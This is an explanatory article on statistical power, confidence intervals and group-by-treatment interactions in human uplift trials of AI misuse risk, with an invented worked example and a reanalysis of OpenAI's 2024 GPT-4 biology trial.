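# What a finding of "no AI uplift" for experts or novices shows: statistical power, group differences and upper bounds in misuse trials

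## Uplift trials, participant groups and four claims that are easily confused

A human uplift trial is an experiment that measures uplift, the change in people's performance on a task caused by access to an AI system. Researchers give the system to some participants, withhold it from others and compare the results. They have run such trials on programmers, lawyers and customer-service staff. AI safety researchers use the same design to estimate misuse risk, for instance whether a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM) would help someone with the laboratory work behind a biological weapon. Participants in these misuse trials work on a harmless substitute for the dangerous task.

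Uplift trials are a new method, and most of them are small. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 researchers who had run such trials and discusses 16 studies, seven of which dealt in some way with worst-case misuse. The studies had from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. Misuse trials often end in a null result, meaning one that is not statistically significant. Judging whether such a result supports the claim that AI does not help novices requires a few statistical ideas.

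### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit participants, record their backgrounds and randomly assign each person to one of two arms. The treatment arm may use the AI system and the internet, while the control arm may use only the internet. The control arm keeps the internet because a would-be attacker already has it, and the trial is meant to measure what AI adds. Random assignment makes the arms alike on average in skill and motivation, so a difference at the end must come from the AI or from chance. Finally, blinded assessors, who do not know which arm each piece of work came from, score the work, and the researchers compare the arms.

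*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the largest public laboratory trial with novices, had 153 people work alone on five laboratory tasks over eight weeks. An independent statistician assigned 77 of them to LLMs plus the internet and 76 to the internet alone, and the researchers blocked LLMs on the control arm's devices and network. Everyone took a four-hour course in using LLMs before the assignment, so the training could not itself create a difference between the arms. Two couriers collected the samples, and staff assessed them in mixed batches. Participants knew which arm they were in because they could tell whether they had access to LLMs.

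The two arms of a trial may differ less in their AI use than planned. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI developers, includes warnings from people who have run such trials that control participants may turn to commercial AI tools after hours and that treatment participants often use the AI less than the researchers expected. Both tend to shrink the measured uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) prefers the term "treatment effect" because "uplift" suggests improvement. The measured effect can also be zero or negative.

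### Why assessments separate novices from experts

Novices and experts would add to misuse risk in different ways. Novices far outnumber experts, so if the wish to cause mass harm is about equally rare in both groups, nearly everyone who has it is a novice. An AI system that enabled novices to build a working weapon would therefore greatly increase the number of capable attackers. But novices start far from that capability and would need a large uplift to reach it. Trained specialists are few but start close to it, so a modest uplift that helped them overcome one remaining obstacle might be enough.

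"Novice" has no fixed meaning, and the *STREAM* standard recommends that researchers state how they defined it. Hong and colleagues admitted people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a trial conducted entirely on computers, defined novices as people with little to no experience of complex biological experiments.

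A researcher who co-authored the laboratory trial, writing for METR, which evaluates AI models, notes that the trial directly addressed only whether a novice could use AI to do laboratory work otherwise out of reach. Trials with experts are harder to run because teams of experts are harder to recruit and success at novel research is harder to define than success at an established procedure.

### The basic statistics in one invented trial

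Suppose researchers recruit 50 novices and 50 experts, a total close to the median that Paskov and colleagues found. They assign half of each group to AI plus internet and half to internet alone, making four cells of 25 people. Each person receives a score from 0 to 100. The average scores are as follows.

| | Internet alone | AI plus internet | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 30 | 38 | 8 |
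| Experts | 55 | 69 | 14 |

The uplift within one kind of participant is a *group effect*, here 38 − 30 = 8 points for novices and 69 − 55 = 14 points for experts. Because the groups are equally large, the *overall effect* is the simple average of the two, 11 points. The difference between the two uplifts, 14 − 8 = 6 points, is the *interaction*. It measures how much more the experts gained than the novices, not how much higher they scored.

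A different 100 people would have produced somewhat different averages. The *standard error* is the typical size of this chance variation in an estimate. Suppose that individual scores within each cell have a standard deviation of 20 points, so that about two thirds of people score within 20 points of their cell's average. The standard error of one cell average is then 20 divided by the square root of 25, or 4 points. An uplift is the difference between two such averages, so its standard error is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points. The interaction combines all four averages, so its standard error is √(4 × 4²), or 8 points. The overall effect is half the sum of the two uplifts, so its standard error is 8/2, or 4 points.

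A *95% confidence interval* extends about two standard errors (1.96) on either side of the estimate. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. The interval shows which true effects are reasonably compatible with the data. The *p-value* is the probability of getting an estimate at least as far from zero as the one observed if the true effect were zero. By convention, a result is significant when the p-value is below 0.05, which here happens exactly when the 95% interval excludes zero.

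| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift in novices | 8 | 5.7 | −3 to 19 | 0.16 |
| Uplift in experts | 14 | 5.7 | 3 to 25 | 0.01 |
| Overall effect | 11 | 4.0 | 3 to 19 | 0.006 |
| Interaction | 6 | 8.0 | −10 to 22 | 0.45 |

Researchers can also express uplift as a ratio, in which case 1 rather than 0 means no effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as the controls, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Even the lower end of that interval is a large uplift, so AI can help novices on those tasks.

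The last idea is *power*, the probability that a trial gives a significant result if the true effect has a stated size. If the true uplift in the invented novices is 10 points, estimates would scatter around 10 with a standard error of 5.7. An estimate has to exceed 1.96 × 5.7, or about 11 points, to be significant, and only 42% of them would. More than half of such trials would therefore report no significant uplift in novices, even though AI had raised their scores by a third. For a true interaction of 10 points, the power is only 24% because the standard error is larger. This is why trials need many more participants to compare groups than to measure an overall effect.

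### Four claims about the same trial

A report on the invented trial might make any of these claims:

- Uplift in novices was not significant.
- Uplift did not differ significantly between novices and experts.
- Uplift in novices is zero.
- Uplift in novices is below a stated size, say 15 points.

The two claims about significance are correct (p = 0.16 and p = 0.45) and describe the results of two statistical tests on data from these 100 people. The claims that uplift is zero and that it is below 15 points are about AI's effect on novices in general, and the trial establishes neither.

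The novices' interval includes zero, but it also includes every value up to 19 points. The best single estimate is 8, and an uplift of 16 points fits the data as well as zero does, since both are 8 points away from that estimate. Reading the result as "no uplift" means picking zero out of a wide range because the test used it as its starting assumption. The result also doesn't support the claim that uplift is below 15 points, because the interval extends past 15.

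Sample size alone can determine whether an uplift is statistically significant. If the four averages stay the same but each cell has 400 people instead of 25, the standard error of the novices' uplift falls to 1.4 points and the interval narrows to between 5 and 11 points. The uplift is now highly significant, but the trial also gives good evidence that it is below 15 points. If 15 points is the smallest uplift that would worry anybody, this significant result is more reassuring than the small trial's null result, which did not rule out an uplift that large.

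A null interaction is even further from showing that novices gain nothing. Suppose AI had raised the novices from 30 to 44 while the experts still went from 55 to 69. Both groups would have gained 14 points, so uplift would not differ between them and the interaction would be exactly zero.

The two null results do not reinforce each other either. If the null interaction is taken to mean that AI helps both groups equally, then novices should be credited with the overall effect of 11 points (p = 0.006). Real reports can contain the same pair of findings. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference on their main outcome, and their tests for moderators (characteristics, such as prior experience, on which uplift may depend) found none.

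In *Saying 'no' with confidence*, Halsey (2025) gives biologists the general rule that a p-value can be evidence against the assumption of no effect but never for it. Halsey also distinguishes methods that test for the absence of any effect from methods that test for the absence of a meaningful one. The second kind is usually enough for misuse risk. No trial is large enough to narrow an interval to exactly zero, but a decision about safeguards requires only good grounds for thinking that uplift is too small to matter. A test against an effect size fixed in advance can provide them.

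Without such a test, researchers can nearly always obtain a finding of "no significant uplift" by keeping the trial small enough. *Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about projects that repeat published experiments, some of which had counted a second non-significant result as confirming the first. *Negative and neutral results matter in abdominal wall surgery* lists other possible causes of such findings that carry over easily to uplift trials, including too few successes in either arm, imprecise measurement, participants who do not follow the protocol and too short a follow-up.

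After a pilot with volunteers, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concluded that seeking statistical power or formal tests makes no sense for such studies, because regulators do not currently face a yes-or-no decision that depends on them. It favours describing how AI changes people's behaviour. In the pilot, the AI gave volunteers false details about the laboratory equipment, which caused substantial confusion that a p-value would not have revealed. This is a fair argument for collecting more than scores. However, Paskov and colleagues describe uplift trials as increasingly informing deployment decisions, and when a report's conclusion about novices from a null result enters such a decision, somebody has to ask how large an uplift the trial could have missed.

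### "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence"

Medical researchers met this problem decades earlier. The standard reference is *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995), a short note in the *British Medical Journal* by two medical statisticians. Feres and Feres (2023), in a paper with the same title, attribute the phrase to the astronomer Carl Sagan. Altman and Bland objected to calling a trial "negative" when it found no significant difference between treatments. The word implies that the trial has shown there is no difference, when usually it has only failed to show that there is one.

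Their main example is a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding. It had 100 patients, although a calculation in the trial's report showed that 1,800 were needed. If the difference the researchers considered worthwhile had existed, the trial would have had a 5% chance of detecting it. A test at the usual threshold also gives a significant result 5% of the time when there is no difference, so the trial could hardly distinguish the two situations. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

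Such mistakes long delayed recognition of the value of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of these drugs, only five of which found a significant effect, although the trials together showed that the drugs cut mortality by 22%. The problem persists. *Bayesian probabilistic statements for communicating clinical trial results* reports a reanalysis of 130 "negative" trials in which, for 23 of the 113 outcomes measured as ratios, the probability that the treatment was better than the control exceeded 90%.

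Altman and Bland accept that doctors should usually not adopt a new treatment without positive evidence in its favour, so a null result there leads to the cautious choice. They doubt that absence of evidence is a good enough reason to do nothing when public health is at stake, and they mention pesticide residues in drinking water and the possible transmission of BSE from cows. AI misuse belongs with these cases, since a wrong conclusion of "no uplift" leaves a hazard in place.

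They advise anyone told that "there is no evidence that A causes B" to ask first whether there are any data and, if there are, to look at the size of the association and its confidence interval, not just the p-value. For the invented novices, that means reporting an uplift of 8 points with an interval from −3 to 19.

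## How to calculate whether a trial could detect a difference between groups

The standard errors in the invented trial were 4 points for the overall effect, 5.7 for the uplift in one group and 8 for the interaction. The ratios between them are the same in every trial with equal arms and equal groups. Anyone who knows how many people took part and how widely their scores varied can therefore work out which effects the trial was likely to detect before seeing the results.

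### Standard errors for a trial of any size

Let N be the total number of participants and σ the standard deviation of scores within a cell. If half the participants are in each group and half of each group is in each arm, each cell has N/4 people. The average score of n people has variance σ²/n (the square of its standard error), and the variance of the difference between two independent averages is the sum of their variances.

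- The overall effect compares N/2 people with N/2 people. Its variance is σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N, so its standard error is 2σ/√N.
- The uplift in one group compares N/4 people with N/4 people. Its variance is 8σ²/N, so its standard error is 2.83σ/√N.
- The interaction uses all four cells. Its variance is 4 × σ²/(N/4) = 16σ²/N, so its standard error is 4σ/√N.

The overall effect is half the sum of the two groups' uplifts, and the interaction is the difference between them. The sum and difference of independent estimates have the same standard error, so the standard error of the overall effect is half that of the interaction.

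The formula for the overall effect assumes that the analysis adjusts for experts scoring higher than novices even without AI. If researchers instead compared everyone who had AI with everyone who did not, scores within each arm would vary more because each arm would mix low-scoring novices with high-scoring experts. In the invented trial, this would raise the standard error of the overall effect from 4 points to about 4.9.

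Most researchers get these estimates from a regression, and how they code the groups changes what the coefficients mean. If they code novices as −0.5 and experts as +0.5, and the arms likewise, the coefficient for AI is the overall effect. If they use 0 and 1 instead, it is the uplift in whichever group they coded as 0, so a reader may mistake the uplift in novices for the overall effect. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2018) simulated outcomes with a standard deviation of 10 for 1,000 people. Switching from the first coding to the second raised the standard error of the treatment coefficient from 0.63 to 0.89, but the interaction's standard error stayed at 1.26.

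### Minimum detectable effects with 100 participants

An estimate is significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect is 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, 80% of estimates will be significant. The minimum detectable effect at 80% power is therefore 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84).

| Quantity | Standard error | Minimum detectable effect | With N = 100 | In the invented trial (σ = 20) |
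|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall effect | 2σ/√N | 5.6σ/√N | 0.56 SD | 11 points |
| Uplift in one group | 2.83σ/√N | 7.9σ/√N | 0.79 SD | 16 points |
| Interaction | 4σ/√N | 11.2σ/√N | 1.12 SD | 22 points |

Here SD is the standard deviation within a cell. Novices who averaged 30 without AI would have to average about 46 with it for the trial to have a good chance of detecting the uplift. The detectable interaction of 22 points is almost as large as the 25-point gap between novices and experts who had only the internet. OpenAI's 2024 trial with biology experts and students also had four cells of 25.

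Published calculations for samples of about this size agree with the formulas. *State policy heterogeneity analyses* (2026) reports a minimum detectable effect of 0.8 SD, which it describes as large, in the best case for comparing the 50 US states, where 25 have a new policy and 25 do not. If the states are split into two equal groups, it puts the minimum detectable effect within one group at roughly 1.2 SD. The formulas give 0.79 and 1.12 SD, slightly lower because they omit a correction for very small samples. *Bloom* (2025), a trial of an AI coaching app with 54 participants, reports a minimum detectable difference of 0.78 SD between its arms. The differences it found were no larger than about 0.2 SD, and it reports that it was underpowered to detect them.

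The same formulas can be solved for the sample size a trial needs. Detecting an overall effect of half a standard deviation takes about 126 people. Detecting an uplift of that size among novices takes 126 novices, and detecting an interaction of that size takes about 500 people.

A reader can also calculate the minimum detectable effect from a published 95% confidence interval by multiplying the interval's width by about 0.71, because the interval is 3.92 standard errors wide and the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 standard errors. The interval for the invented novices runs from −3 to 19, a width of 22 points, so their minimum detectable effect is about 16 points, as shown in the table.

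### Where the factors of 4 and 16 come from

The number of people a trial needs to detect an interaction depends on the interaction's size. If the interaction is k times the overall effect, its ratio of effect to standard error is k/2 times that of the overall effect, because its standard error is twice as large. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so detecting the interaction with the same power as the overall effect takes (2/k)² = 4/k² times as many people.

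The table applies this to a trial with 80% power to detect an overall effect of 10 points. The power in the last column counts only significant results in the right direction.

| Uplift in novices | Uplift in experts | Interaction | Sample needed, relative to the overall effect | Power for the interaction in the original trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 11 | 2 | 100 times | 5% |
| 7.5 | 12.5 | 5 | 16 times | 10% |
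| 5 | 15 | 10 | 4 times | 29% |
| 0 | 20 | 20 | the same | 80% |

Gelman's factor of 16 applies to the row where the interaction is half the overall effect. Gelman's second post under the same title (2023) explains the reasoning with further examples. Its calculations are right, but it states several of the ratios backwards, such as saying that the main effect needs four times the sample of the interaction. *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* has a table with the same steps for trials with a main effect of 0.3 SD. It lists 664 people for an interaction of 0.6 SD, 2,656 for 0.3 SD and 10,624 for 0.15 SD. These totals are higher than an 80% power calculation would give, but each is exactly four times the one before.

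Medical statisticians had reached these figures by simulation well before Gelman's post. In *Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials*, Brookes and colleagues (2001) simulated trials with two arms and two groups and counted how often each test detected the effects they had built in. To match the power of the test for the overall effect, the interaction test needed four times the sample when the interaction was as large as the overall effect, and at least 100 times when it was below 20% of that effect. When the interaction was twice the overall effect, its test had at least as much power without a larger sample. Results were very similar for continuous scores, yes/no outcomes and survival times once a trial had 200 people. *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials* (Brookes and colleagues, 2004) reports the 29% power in the table.

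In the last row of the table, where only experts benefit, detecting the interaction takes no more people than detecting the overall effect. This is only because including novices, who gain nothing, makes the overall effect half as large as the experts' gain. Detecting the interaction still takes four times as many people as detecting the experts' gain in a trial of experts alone.

Simonsohn (2014), on the methods blog Data Colada, compared sample sizes for psychology experiments, where researchers often show an effect in one study and then test in a second whether some condition removes it. To have the same power, the second study needs at least twice as many people per cell, and it has four cells instead of two. If the first study had 100 participants, the second needs 400 if the condition removes the whole effect, and 800 if it removes only 70%. Keeping the original cell size lowers the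 power from 80% to 51%, even when the condition removes the whole effect.

Simonsohn's example was a well-known experiment in which people found cartoons funnier while holding a pen in their teeth than in their lips. The first study had 31 people per cell. The second tested whether the effect shrank when people held the pen only after seeing the cartoons. That test needed at least 62 people per cell, but the study had 21. The interaction was not significant, and the researchers treated that as support for their theory.

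### What happens when an underpowered comparison succeeds

Low power also distorts significant results. Suppose that AI truly raises novices' scores by 8.4 points and experts' by 14, close to the averages in the invented trial. The overall effect is then 11.2 points, which a trial of 100 people has 80% power to detect, and the interaction is half that, 5.6 points. The interaction's standard error is 8 points, so its true value is only 0.7 standard errors from zero. About 10% of trials will produce a significant estimate, which has to exceed 15.7 points, well above the true 5.6.

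Each of those estimates is at least 2.8 times the true interaction. According to Gelman's simulation, they average 2.4 standard errors, which here is between 19 and 20 points, more than three times the true interaction. The overall effect is estimated independently of the interaction, so its estimate still averages 11.2 points in these trials. On average, these trials would therefore show experts gaining about 21 points and novices between 1 and 2. A reader would conclude that AI does almost nothing for novices, although it had raised their scores by more than a quarter.

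Many researchers skip the interaction test and test each group separately, which can suggest a difference between groups where none exists. Suppose AI helps both groups equally and the trial has 80% power for the overall effect. Each group's own test then has 51% power, because it uses half the people. The two tests are independent, so exactly one group will show a significant uplift in about half of all such trials. In simulations by Brookes and colleagues, only one group showed a significant effect in 7% to 64% of trials, depending on the design. The interaction test gave a false positive in the expected 5% of trials when the groups did not differ. In their 2001 report, Brookes and colleagues also warn against trusting an apparent lack of difference unless researchers planned the trial's size with interactions in mind.

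### Does the factor of 16 assume its own conclusion?

Gelman's estimate that detecting an interaction takes 16 times the sample size needed to detect the overall effect combines two factors of 4. One comes from the interaction's standard error, which is twice that of the overall effect, and the other from assuming that the interaction is half the size of the overall effect. Readers of Gelman's first post objected that an interaction need not be that size, and one wrote that without this assumption the claim seems to reduce to the unsurprising fact that small effects are hard to detect. Gelman replied that the factor from the standard error remains even when the interaction is as large as the overall effect. He defended one half as a useful starting point for typical interactions, but agreed that 16 applies only under those assumptions.

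*Is it really difficult to detect interactions?*, a tutorial from the MRC CBU, a Cambridge research unit, argues that interactions are in principle as easy to detect as main effects. In its simulation of a two-by-two experiment with 40 people, the power was about 35% for both. But the simulation codes both factors as −1 and 1 and gives the main effects and the interaction equal regression coefficients. On that scale, an overall effect is twice its coefficient, while the difference between two groups' uplifts is four times its coefficient. Equal coefficients therefore make the interaction twice as large as the overall effect, which means that one group gets all the uplift and the other gets none. The tutorial's arithmetic matches Gelman's, but the two differ over which interactions to expect.

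Evidence from psychology suggests that studies are usually too small to detect interactions reliably. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* (Sommet et al., 2023) examined 159 studies from influential journals and found a median power of 18% for interactions of typical size. *In Search of the Lost Interaction* (Schweizer and Köppel, 2025) discusses an analysis of replication attempts in which 8 of 41 interactions replicated, compared with 48 of 90 other effects. Schweizer and Köppel think low power is an especially promising explanation. Measurement error may also have contributed, as may researchers searching through groups until one gave a significant result.

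Uplift trials still shouldn't rely on the one-half assumption. Novices may be unable to act on advice that experts can use, or experts may already know everything the AI can tell them, and either would produce a large interaction. It is safer to calculate the minimum detectable interaction in points or percentage points, then ask whether a smaller difference in uplift between novices and experts would matter.

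### Unequal groups

Experts are hard to recruit, so real trials often have fewer experts than novices. Let q be the share of participants in one group, with each group still split equally between the arms. The uplift has variance 4σ²/(Nq) in that group and 4σ²/(N(1−q)) in the other. These add to 4σ²/(Nq(1−q)), so the standard error of the interaction is 2σ/√(Nq(1−q)). With q = 0.5, this equals the earlier 4σ/√N.

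For a trial of 100 people, the minimum detectable effects in standard deviations are:

| Size of the two groups | Uplift in the smaller group | Uplift in the larger group | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 1.12 |
| 30 and 70 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 1.22 |
| 20 and 80 | 1.25 | 0.63 | 1.40 |
| 10 and 90 | 1.77 | 0.59 | 1.87 |

A mild imbalance between the numbers of experts and novices reduces power only slightly. When the imbalance is severe, power depends almost entirely on the size of the smaller group, so adding more novices to a trial with ten experts barely improves it. Unequal treatment and control arms have a similar effect. Spybrook, Kelcey and Dong (2016), in *Power for Detecting Treatment by Moderator Effects*, give the example of a trial in which 28 schools receive a programme and 12 do not. For power calculations, those 40 schools are equivalent to 33.6 schools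 split equally between the arms.

### Outcomes that are either success or failure

Misuse trials often record whether a person completed a task. If the probability of success is p, this outcome has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)). The formulas work reasonably well when each cell contains a fair number of successes and failures, but they become unreliable when almost nobody succeeds, which is common among novices on hard tasks.

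If none of 25 novices succeeds without AI and five of another 25 succeed with it, Fisher's exact test, the usual test for such small counts, gives a p-value of 0.0502. This is just above the 0.05 threshold, so the uplift is not statistically significant. Six successes would be significant. If novices never succeed without AI, their true success rate with it must be about 30% for 80% of such trials to produce six or more successes. If AI enabled one novice in five to do something none could do before, 62% of such trials would show no significant difference.

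When some people in the control group succeed, detecting even a large relative increase can require many participants. A trial needs roughly 180 novices in each arm to detect a rise in the success rate from 4% to 12%.

The size of an interaction, and even its direction, can also depend on the scale. Suppose AI raises novices' success rate from 4% to 12% and experts' from 40% to 60%. Experts gain more in percentage points (20 against 8). Novices gain more in relative terms, because their rate triples while the experts' rate rises by half. The odds ratio is also higher for novices (3.3 against 2.25). *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* (Walter and Belo, 2023) calculates power on all three scales for trials that test two treatments at once, and lists the control group's success rate among the factors that determine power. Researchers should therefore choose the scale before they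 see the data. Percentage points are the natural choice for estimating how many additional people could complete a task, because that number depends on the absolute change.

### Experience measured on a scale, or measured badly

Researchers can record years of experience instead of sorting people into two groups, and estimate how uplift changes with each year. The standard error of that slope is 2σ/(s√N), where s is the standard deviation of participants' experience. The formula for unequal groups is a special case, because a variable that is 1 for experts and 0 for novices has a standard deviation of √(q(1−q)).

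Doubling the spread of participants' experience makes a trial as much more sensitive to changes in uplift with experience as quadrupling the number of participants. Suppose a trial has 100 people whose scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. If their experience has a standard deviation of five years, the smallest change in uplift the trial can detect is about 2 points per year of experience. If they are all beginners and the standard deviation is one year, the smallest detectable change is 11 points per year, and the trial would need 25 times as many people to match the first. Hong and colleagues' trial had a two-week limit on hands-on experience, which left very little variation for testing whether such experience changed the uplift.

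Errors in measuring expertise make the interaction look smaller. Suppose novices gain 5 points and experts 15, but 15% of the people in each group belong in the other, perhaps because job titles are a poor guide to practical skill. The group labelled novices then gains 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × 15 = 6.5 points on average, and the group labelled experts gains 13.5. The measured difference is 7 points instead of the true 10, so detecting it takes about twice as many people. In MRC CBU's simulations of variables measured on a scale, measurement noise likewise reduced power more for the interaction than for the main effects.

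In a comment on Gelman's 2023 post, the psychologist W. W. Wittmann argued that even 16 is too optimistic, because experimenters rarely check how closely participants followed their assigned treatment. In an uplift trial, controls who secretly use AI and treatment-arm participants who neglect it also shrink the interaction if they are equally common among novices and experts. If experts ignore the AI more often than novices do, the trial can show a difference between the groups even when the AI would help both equally if they used it, or hide a real difference in how much it would help them.

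### Teams and repeated tasks

Some uplift trials assign whole teams, or score each person on several tasks. Results from the same team or person are then not independent, and N could mean the number of teams, people or tasks. Education researchers have studied this problem in trials that assign whole schools to a programme. Students in one school tend to resemble each other, so the precision of the overall effect depends much more on the number of schools than on the number of students.

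Spybrook and colleagues derive the same factors of 4 and 16 for the variances of the overall effect and the interaction, with schools in place of people. In their example, researchers hope to detect an overall effect of 0.2 SD and an interaction of 0.1 SD in 40 schools with 100 students each. The power is 56% for the overall effect but only 9% for a difference in the effect between urban and rural schools. With 70 schools, these figures rise to 80% and 13%. A difference in the effect between boys and girls is much easier to detect, with a power of 48% in 40 schools and 71% in 70. Each school contains both boys and girls, so whatever raises or lowers a whole school's scores cancels out of the comparison.

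The same pattern appears in real trial plans. In *Learning From Cluster Randomized Trials in Education*, Spybrook, Zhang and colleagues (2020) calculated minimum detectable effects for 37 trials funded by the US Department of Education's research branch. The average was 0.21 SD for the overall effect, about the size that educational programmes typically achieve. It was 0.19 SD for differences between kinds of student, but 0.48 SD for differences between kinds of school. Among trials that assigned individual teachers, it was 0.37 SD for differences between kinds of teacher.

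Having more students let a trial detect much smaller differences between groups of students. One trial, with 52 schools and about 673 students per school, could detect a difference as small as 0.03 to 0.05 SD. Another, with 60 teachers and eight students per teacher, could detect only differences of at least 0.33 to 0.39 SD, although the two trials had fairly similar precision for the overall effect.

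In an uplift trial with several tasks per person, the person corresponds to the school. Expertise is a characteristic of the person, as location is of a school, so giving 25 experts ten tasks each is not equivalent to testing 250 experts. More tasks per person make each person's score more reliable, but the trial still has only 25 experts in that cell. The extra tasks help much more in testing whether AI is more useful for some kinds of task than for others, because each person can attempt both kinds.

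### Simulation when no formula fits

A trial may combine several of these complications, with unequal groups, rare successes and repeated tasks. Researchers can then calculate its power by simulating it:

1. Choose the number of people in each cell and assume a true average or success rate for each, including the difference in uplift that the trial should be able to detect. Add the expected spread, resemblance between repeated results, dropouts and errors in classifying expertise.
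2. Generate random results for every imaginary participant from those assumptions.
3. Analyse the results exactly as the trial plan prescribes, and record the estimate, its confidence interval and whether it is significant.
4. Repeat the second and third steps several thousand times. The share of significant results is the power.
5. Vary the assumed difference until the power reaches 80%. That difference is the minimum detectable effect.

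Data Colada's *RCode validating 2n rule* (2014) is a short program of this kind. It draws random scores for four cells, tests the simple effect in one simulated study and the interaction in another, and repeats this as many times as the user chooses. In the discussion under the 2018 post, Gelman says simulation is more trustworthy and flexible than the formula, and that the formula is mainly useful for understanding what is going on.

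The simulation is also worth running with the true interaction set to zero. About 5% of the simulated trials should then be significant, and a much higher share means that the planned analysis is faulty. Another run, with a realistic interaction, shows how much the significant estimates would exaggerate the true interaction on average. A thousand simulated trials can estimate a power of 80% to within about 2.5 percentage points, and ten thousand can estimate it to within less than one.

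## How to read a trial that reports experts and students separately

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial with the same layout as the invented one: two groups of 50 people, each split evenly between two arms. Later models have long since overtaken GPT-4, the AI system it tested, so the trial is now interesting mainly for how people interpreted it. The data don't support the conclusion some people drew, that GPT-4 helped nobody, or the one others drew, that it helped experts but not students.

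### The design and the results

The experts were biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and the students had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Everyone worked alone for up to five hours on five written research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and nobody did any laboratory work. A blinded outside expert scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. OpenAI also recorded how long people took and how difficult they found the tasks.

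The average gains with GPT-4, in points, were:

| | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

OpenAI saw no clear gain in innovation or speed. It cautioned that the gains in completeness may partly reflect the length of GPT-4's answers, since people searching the web do not write down everything they find. None of the differences was statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

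### How correcting for many tests can hide uplift

OpenAI compared the arms on five outcomes, for five tasks, in two groups, which makes 50 comparisons. If GPT-4 had no effect and every test used the usual threshold of 0.05, an average of two or three would be significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.001 here.

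The tests were one-sided, so they could detect only improvement. This makes uplift easier to detect, because an estimate has to exceed 1.64 standard errors instead of 1.96. The correction raises the threshold to 3.09 standard errors, which more than cancels this advantage. If one group's test would detect a true uplift 80% of the time without the correction, it would detect it only 27% of the time with the correction. The minimum detectable effect in a group of 50 rises from 0.70 to 1.11 standard deviations.

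Testing each task separately reduces power further, because a person's score on one task is a noisier measure than their average over five. The scoring rules probably added to the noise, because participants who missed a preliminary step received no points for the more advanced steps. As Walsh (2024) pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, someone who made one early mistake and got everything else right would score about the same as someone who got nothing right.

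According to a footnote in the paper, the difference would have been statistically significant if OpenAI had assessed only total accuracy and so had not adjusted for multiple comparisons.

Bonferroni correction is useful when a researcher might otherwise announce whichever of 50 results happened to look impressive. In a misuse trial, it reduces false alarms but makes real uplift easier to miss. Each outcome researchers add also makes uplift harder to detect in all the others. If accuracy had been the only outcome, there would have been ten tests and a threshold of 0.005. Recording how hard people found the tasks therefore made it harder to show that GPT-4 had improved their answers.

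### How precisely the trial measured the gap

The experts' accuracy rose by 0.63 points more than the students'. With 100 people, the smallest interaction the trial had 80% power to detect was 1.12σ, where σ is the standard deviation of people's average scores. The trial therefore had 80% power to detect a 0.63-point gap only if σ was below about 0.56 points (0.63/1.12), which would be a very small spread on a ten-point scale.

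OpenAI's account of significance shows that scores varied more than this. If the experts' gain of 0.88 points was significant in a one-sided test at 0.05, it was at least 1.68 standard errors from zero, so σ was below about 1.9. If it was not significant at 0.001, it was less than 3.27 standard errors from zero, so σ was above about 0.95. These limits assume that scores varied equally in both groups. The footnote does not specify a group, but it can hardly refer to the students. Their gain of 0.25 points would be significant only if σ were about 0.5, and the experts' much larger gain would then easily have stayed significant after the correction.

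The table gives approximate 95% intervals for three values of σ within that range.

| σ | Uplift in experts | Uplift in students | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.33 to 1.43 | −0.30 to 0.80 | −0.15 to 1.41 |
| 1.5 | 0.05 to 1.71 | −0.58 to 1.08 | −0.55 to 1.81 |
| 1.8 | −0.12 to 1.88 | −0.75 to 1.25 | −0.78 to 2.04 |

In every row, the interval for the gap includes both zero and values more than twice the observed gap. If the true gap was 0.63 points, the trial had between a 13% and a 38% chance of detecting it. If σ is 1.5, a trial would need about 700 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size.

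### One significant result and one non-significant result

In the middle row, the experts' gain has an uncorrected one-sided p-value of 0.02 and the students' gain has one of 0.28. A test of the difference between the two gains gives a p-value of 0.29, so the data are quite compatible with equal uplift in both groups and don't show that GPT-4 helped experts more than students.

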